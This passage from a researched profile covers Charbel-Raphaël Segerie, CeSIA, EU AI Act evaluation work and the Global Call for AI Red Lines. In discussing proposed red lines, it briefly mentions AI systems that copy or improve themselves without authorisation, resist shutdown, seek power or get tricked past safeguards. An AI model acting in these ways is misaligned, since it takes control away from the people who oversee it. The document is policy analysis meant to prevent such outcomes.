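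The comparison is a good one on self-assessment. CeSIA pointed out in a July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), that under the AI Act companies evaluate their own models against limits of acceptable risk they set themselves. The comparison is weaker on the remedy. Regulators could raise capital requirements after 2008 because they could already measure a bank's safety margin in money. Nobody has an agreed unit for the chance that an AI system will help someone build a weapon or escape human control. This may be why CeSIA put technical definitions of risk first on its list.

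CeSIA also commissioned the polling company OpinionWay to survey French people about AI, in order to show that voters were on its side. Only 8% wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down considerably or pause it. Respondents preferred that AI prioritize "safety, rights and ethics" over "performance and innovation" by 62% to 21%. Three quarters feared losing control of some AI systems, and nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

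CeSIA's summary gives neither the sample size nor the exact question behind the 8% and the 42%. Together the two figures cover only half of the respondents, and the rest presumably chose something in between or had no opinion. The poll therefore shows that very few people want to go faster, but not that a majority wants a marked slowdown. The choice between safety and performance also put three attractive words on one side, which probably helped that side. Still, only very odd wording could turn real enthusiasm for acceleration into 8%. The recruitment post described the gap between what citizens want and what their institutions do as "large, and underexploited", which makes the poll's purpose fairly clear.

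CeSIA later analysed 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance. It found that 73% mentioned safety and that binding measures were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies. These results are weaker evidence of world opinion than the poll is of French opinion, because people who respond to such a consultation are likely to favour governing AI.

### Evaluation work for the EU

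The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, has hired outside specialists to help assess the models' risks. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the office set aside €9.08 million and divided the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth is for software to test AI agents.

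Segerie's CV lists a role from 2026 to 2028 on the fourth lot, harmful manipulation, in a consortium with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp. The consortium is to study how AI systems might distort what people believe or do, for example through deception or personalised persuasion. Segerie focuses on risk modelling, working out step by step how a model could lead to harm so that evaluators know what to test for. Contractors on these lots also run workshops with the AI Office, develop tests, write a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and monitor how the risk changes.

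The evidence for CeSIA's part in this is Segerie's CV and ai-phi's announcement of a February 2026 talk. The announcement calls CeSIA "an official evaluator for the EU AI Act", which overstates the role. The contractors supply technical help, and the Commission decides whether a company has broken the law. An outside source, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, confirms that the Commission awarded at least one of the other lots, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, to a team with EquiStamp as one of its subcontractors.

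CeSIA is also campaigning for the Commission to use its powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to have general-purpose models evaluated, order corrections and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. On 9 July CeSIA, six other European organisations and a group of researchers and politicians that included Bengio and Russell sent the Commission's president an open letter asking for diligent enforcement. CeSIA is helping to design the Commission's assessments while publicly pressing it to be strict. A company unhappy with its assessment could object to this dual role, although the objection would be stronger if CeSIA were deciding cases.

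### Segerie's views on treaties and research

In LessWrong comments written by spring 2025, Segerie went further than CeSIA's official positions at the time. He supported a treaty against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and called it "the only reasonable option". He described the treaty as a Schelling point, a solution that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. The alternative he had in mind was a "pivotal act", in which one company uses a very powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He thought this was undemocratic and probably not technically feasible.

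Some people on the forum doubted that regulation was worth pursuing. One had written that any rules the activists managed to pass would be "mostly fake", and that lobbyists were mainly improving their status among officials in Washington. Segerie had some sympathy with the remark about status but disagreed about the rules. He pointed to the AI Act and to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that never became law. He considered SB 1047 a near miss that would have been really helpful.

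The greatest obstacle to a treaty is political. At the Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios said on behalf of the Trump administration that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. CeSIA replied that other countries could move ahead anyway. That is true of many kinds of regulation, but much less true of a ban on superintelligence, which would not solve the coordination problem if it left out the country with many of the leading companies.

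If very powerful AI is only months or a few years away, long-term theoretical work on how to make it safe may not be finished in time. Segerie guessed that such short timelines make this research about ten times less useful. He disagreed with researchers who think it is worth doing anyway because future AI systems could complete a half-finished theory. He argued that it takes time away from governance and from safety work on existing systems, and that a mistaken theory might send the future AI systems in the wrong direction. He also suspected that theorists found the argument for continuing attractive because it justified what they were already doing.

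The point about lost hours depends on who is doing the research, since a mathematician who would be bad at policy work gives up little by staying with theory. The case for leaving unfinished theories to future systems also gets stronger as AI gets better at research, which people with short timelines expect. Segerie offered no calculation for the factor of ten, and his suspicion about motives applies equally to him, since he directs a policy organisation and thinks more people should work on policy.

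### Posts in 2026

The latest dated event on Segerie's CV is a workshop in March 2026. At that point he was executive director of CeSIA, a contractor for the EU on harmful manipulation, head teacher of the Turing Seminar and scientific director of the *AI Safety Atlas*. He also called himself founder and curriculum designer of ML4Good. The OECD and ai-phi confirm his post at CeSIA. CeSIA was still active in July, but its newsletter that month doesn't include the director's name, so the evidence that he still held the post at the end of the year is indirect.

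The CV also lists Segerie as an "OECD AI Expert" since 2024, through the organisation's expert network, ONE AI. The OECD's page lists him as an observer in that network and a contributor to its blog, the AI Wonk.

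## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 to 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open letter whose signatories want governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on things that AI must never do or be used for. Segerie started the campaign and led it with Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They launched it at the UN General Assembly in New York on 22 September 2025. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

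### What the signatories want

The four-paragraph letter warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and that people may find advanced systems increasingly hard to control. It urges governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but does not list specific lines.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples in the questions and answers on its website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. Some would prohibit uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for social scoring and mass surveillance, or deploying systems that pass themselves off as human. Others would prohibit developers from building an AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, or one that nobody can shut down after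 losing control of it. A few already have official support. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and all 193 member states of UNESCO have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance.

The campaign proposes to enforce the red lines through a treaty, so that companies couldn't escape them by moving to a more lenient country. Each government would write the treaty into its own law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international inspection body, like the one CeSIA called for after the Delhi summit, would check compliance.

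Segerie worked out some of the details in an article for the OECD, which his CV says he published with Stuart Russell. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* explains that a ban on a use binds the user, while a ban on a behaviour binds the developer. If the law only forbids using AI to make biological weapons, a company may still sell a model that could help someone make them. If it forbids models from giving that help, the company has to build a model that refuses, even when a user tries to trick it.

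Such a rule needs a definition precise enough to test. The article recommends starting with cases that are clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable, then studying the ones in between until little doubt is left. This should be fairly easy for self-replication, since copying is an identifiable act. It is much harder for "power-seeking", because an AI that acquires more computing power may only be trying to finish its assigned task.

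Once regulators had drawn a line, developers would have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross it. The article compares this with nuclear power, where an operator has to demonstrate an extremely low chance of failure before starting a reactor. According to the article, the makers of today's large language models "probably" can't provide such a proof, because they don't understand the models well enough and people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. The article argues that developers who can't provide one should find other ways to build AI, which fits Segerie's earlier interest in systems made of readable code.

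A high standard of proof would make the red lines far more restrictive than they first appear. *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (Pillay, 2025) described them as narrow prohibitions and not a blanket moratorium on innovation. But a company that had to prove with high confidence that its chatbot would never cross them might be unable to release it at all. How much the lines would stop depends mostly on the standard of proof, which the letter doesn't mention.

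### From Beijing and Paris to the United Nations

The idea of AI red lines predated the Global Call. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports on a meeting in Beijing in March of that year, where Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, called for red lines to prevent catastrophic risks. Bengio also backed an earlier op-ed on the subject, and panellists at CeSIA's Paris symposium discussed the subject too. Some of Segerie's colleagues thought they could finish an open letter within ten days of the Paris summit in February 2025. It took until September, and Segerie admitted that his more cautious estimate had also been wrong by a factor of about ten.

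CeSIA organised the campaign with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which Russell founded. Twenty other organisations were partners. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the letter at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary, according to the launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the letter, also described her speech that day in *AI red lines*.

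Two days later, on 24 September according to UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, the Security Council held an open debate on AI. Bengio told the Council that 200 experts had come together "to support the development of international red lines". The summary at the top of Segerie's CV describes the Call as "presented" at the Security Council, but a later entry more accurately describes it as "highlighted" there by Bengio.

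The campaign's website lists Segerie and Iliadis as lead organisers and Mark Nitzberg, of the Berkeley centre, as an organiser. The Future Society also describes itself as a co-presenter, so Segerie's claim to have co-led the campaign is well supported. He claims on his CV to have initiated it, and CeSIA also describes itself as the initiator.

In the press, Segerie's case was mainly about timing. Pillay reported Segerie's fear that a few organisations with vast computing resources could cross dangerous thresholds before any law was in place, when remedies might come too late. Field and Welle (2025) covered the demand for limits by 2026 on abilities such as self-replication and designing deadly weapons in The Verge's *A 'Global Call for AI Red Lines' Sounds the Alarm*. Segerie's CV gives a total of more than 300 media mentions, which is hard to check, but the coverage was certainly wide.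 The news agency AFP reported the launch, and its story ran as far away as Malaysia, where The Star published it as *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).

At launch, the letter had more than 200 individual signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, and 70 organisations. By March 2026, Segerie's CV listed 12 Nobel laureates among the signatories. By July, the campaign's website listed more than 300 people, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, and 90 organisations. The earlier counts of laureates did not include Turing Award winners.

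The CV's figure of "10 former heads of state" is wrong, or at least badly abbreviated. The press release counted nine former heads of state or ministers, and the website's figure of 11 in July also included ministers. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* found only two former heads of state among the signatories at launch.

The list is still impressive, particularly for an organisation as small as CeSIA. It includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, several Chinese academics and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. But few of the signatories could commit a government to anything. China's representative at the Security Council debate said that AI must remain under human control. The United States rejected international oversight of AI at the same General Assembly, according to an NBC News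 headline recorded in MIT's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* (2025).

### Breadth against precision

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected there that the Call asks for red lines without saying what they are. Segerie replied that the organisers had put examples in the FAQ instead. This answers only part of the objection, because the FAQ says that the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red lines and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* made the same complaint more sarcastically.

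The vagueness was partly deliberate. Another reader was disappointed that the letter didn't mention human extinction. Segerie answered that the organisers had hesitated for a long time, but that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which they saw as a step towards most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early signatories had also told them that this was more concrete for policymakers.

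Every specific red line would have put off some signatories. An economist worried about surveillance and an OpenAI researcher worried about self-replicating software can sign the same general letter without agreeing on a single prohibition. Marcus signed even though he couldn't fully endorse the word "soon" in the warning about AI surpassing people, and disagreed about what current models were doing. Choosing breadth was reasonable for a first letter meant to get the subject onto the UN's agenda. But it makes the signatures weak evidence of support for any particular rule, and governments can praise the idea for years without deciding anything.

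Other readers questioned the examples. One asked whether superintelligence itself should be the most important red line, since bans on particular weapons or behaviours might do little to restrain a system far more capable than people. The reply was that the line on self-improvement would cover the precursors of such a system. The reader answered that AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, and that adding a person to approve each step might not slow them much. Nobody in the exchange specified how much automation the line should allow.

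Verification was also a problem. The FAQ cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, and a commenter objected that the treaty had no means of checking compliance and that the Soviet Union had secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. The organisers said they knew of the problem, had mentioned enforcement in the letter because of it, and might add a caveat. By July 2026 the FAQ had no such caveat, but it did include a better example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which created an inspection body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

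### Workshops in Delhi and Paris

The campaign had hoped that countries would endorse some initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026. They didn't, but on the sidelines CeSIA co-organised a workshop called "Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks". According to Segerie's CV, officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO took part. The workshop's title came from a discussion at a larger conference in London the previous December. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes that conference as building on the Call.

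A second February workshop took place at UNESCO in Paris. Segerie writes that its participants reached consensus on the "political bottlenecks" for red lines, which are the obstacles to agreement rather than the red lines themselves.

The campaign counts six workshops in five countries within six months. The organisers report that the same six subjects came up "independently" at every one: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. "Independently" overstates it, since the campaign helped to convene the meetings and had already published examples of possible lines. Deciding where to draw the line within each subject is also harder than agreeing on the subjects. Almost everyone opposes AI that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, but a model that explains ordinary virology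 helps a little, and somebody has to decide how much help is too much.

Segerie's most practical step toward an answer may have been a March workshop in London that CeSIA organised with the research organisation FAR.AI. Representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies compared the risk thresholds in their safety policies and discussed how to harmonise them. An international standard could start from those thresholds, but the companies would then have written much of the standard that binds them.

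### A narrower demand and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI. France was not among them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. CeSIA had by then spent two years trying to influence the French government.

Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The three organizations cited the end-of-2026 goal and asked governments to limit RSI until it could be done safely, with a common threshold that was based on the companies' own limits and that outsiders could verify. They also asked for an authority with power over systems that companies use only internally, and for auditors who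 could choose their own tests and publish the results.

This was much more precise than the Global Call, but it attracted far fewer names. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, none of them Nobel laureates. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the organisers had spent months collecting signatures for the first letter and the second had been open for only a few days. Still, the difference is roughly what one would expect if more precise demands attract less support. The statement also didn't specify where the threshold should be, so the question from LessWrong remained unanswered a year later.

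President Macron then hosted his own meeting on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

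One commitment comes close to a proposed red line. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Segerie had expected a gap around internal use to undermine the EU's rules. But a promise of an off switch is weaker than a ban on building systems that can't be switched off, and no outsider has to check that the switch works. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On sharing warnings about serious incidents, they recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

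Stanciuc reported that CeSIA considered the declaration too weak. The criticism is fair because the signatories set no common limit on risk, so a company can keep every promise in the text and still decide for itself how much danger is acceptable. The Paris Call does commit them to work on shared evaluation methods, which any enforceable red line would need.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The campaign set a fairly modest goal for the end of 2026, which did not require a finished treaty. The UN General Assembly could meet it by taking up a resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing governments could meet it by launching treaty talks through a joint ministerial statement. As of early December, there is no sign of either, and with less than four weeks left, the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

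Governments and the UN have instead begun to set later dates. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global pact on AI safety, according to BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*, and France's minister said Europe had a strong role to play in shaping the rules. The United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting.

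These proposals are closer to what Segerie wanted than anything governments were discussing at the Paris summit of February 2025. No one can say how much of the change is due to the Call, because AI also became much more capable over the same period and the heads of the leading companies began asking for oversight.
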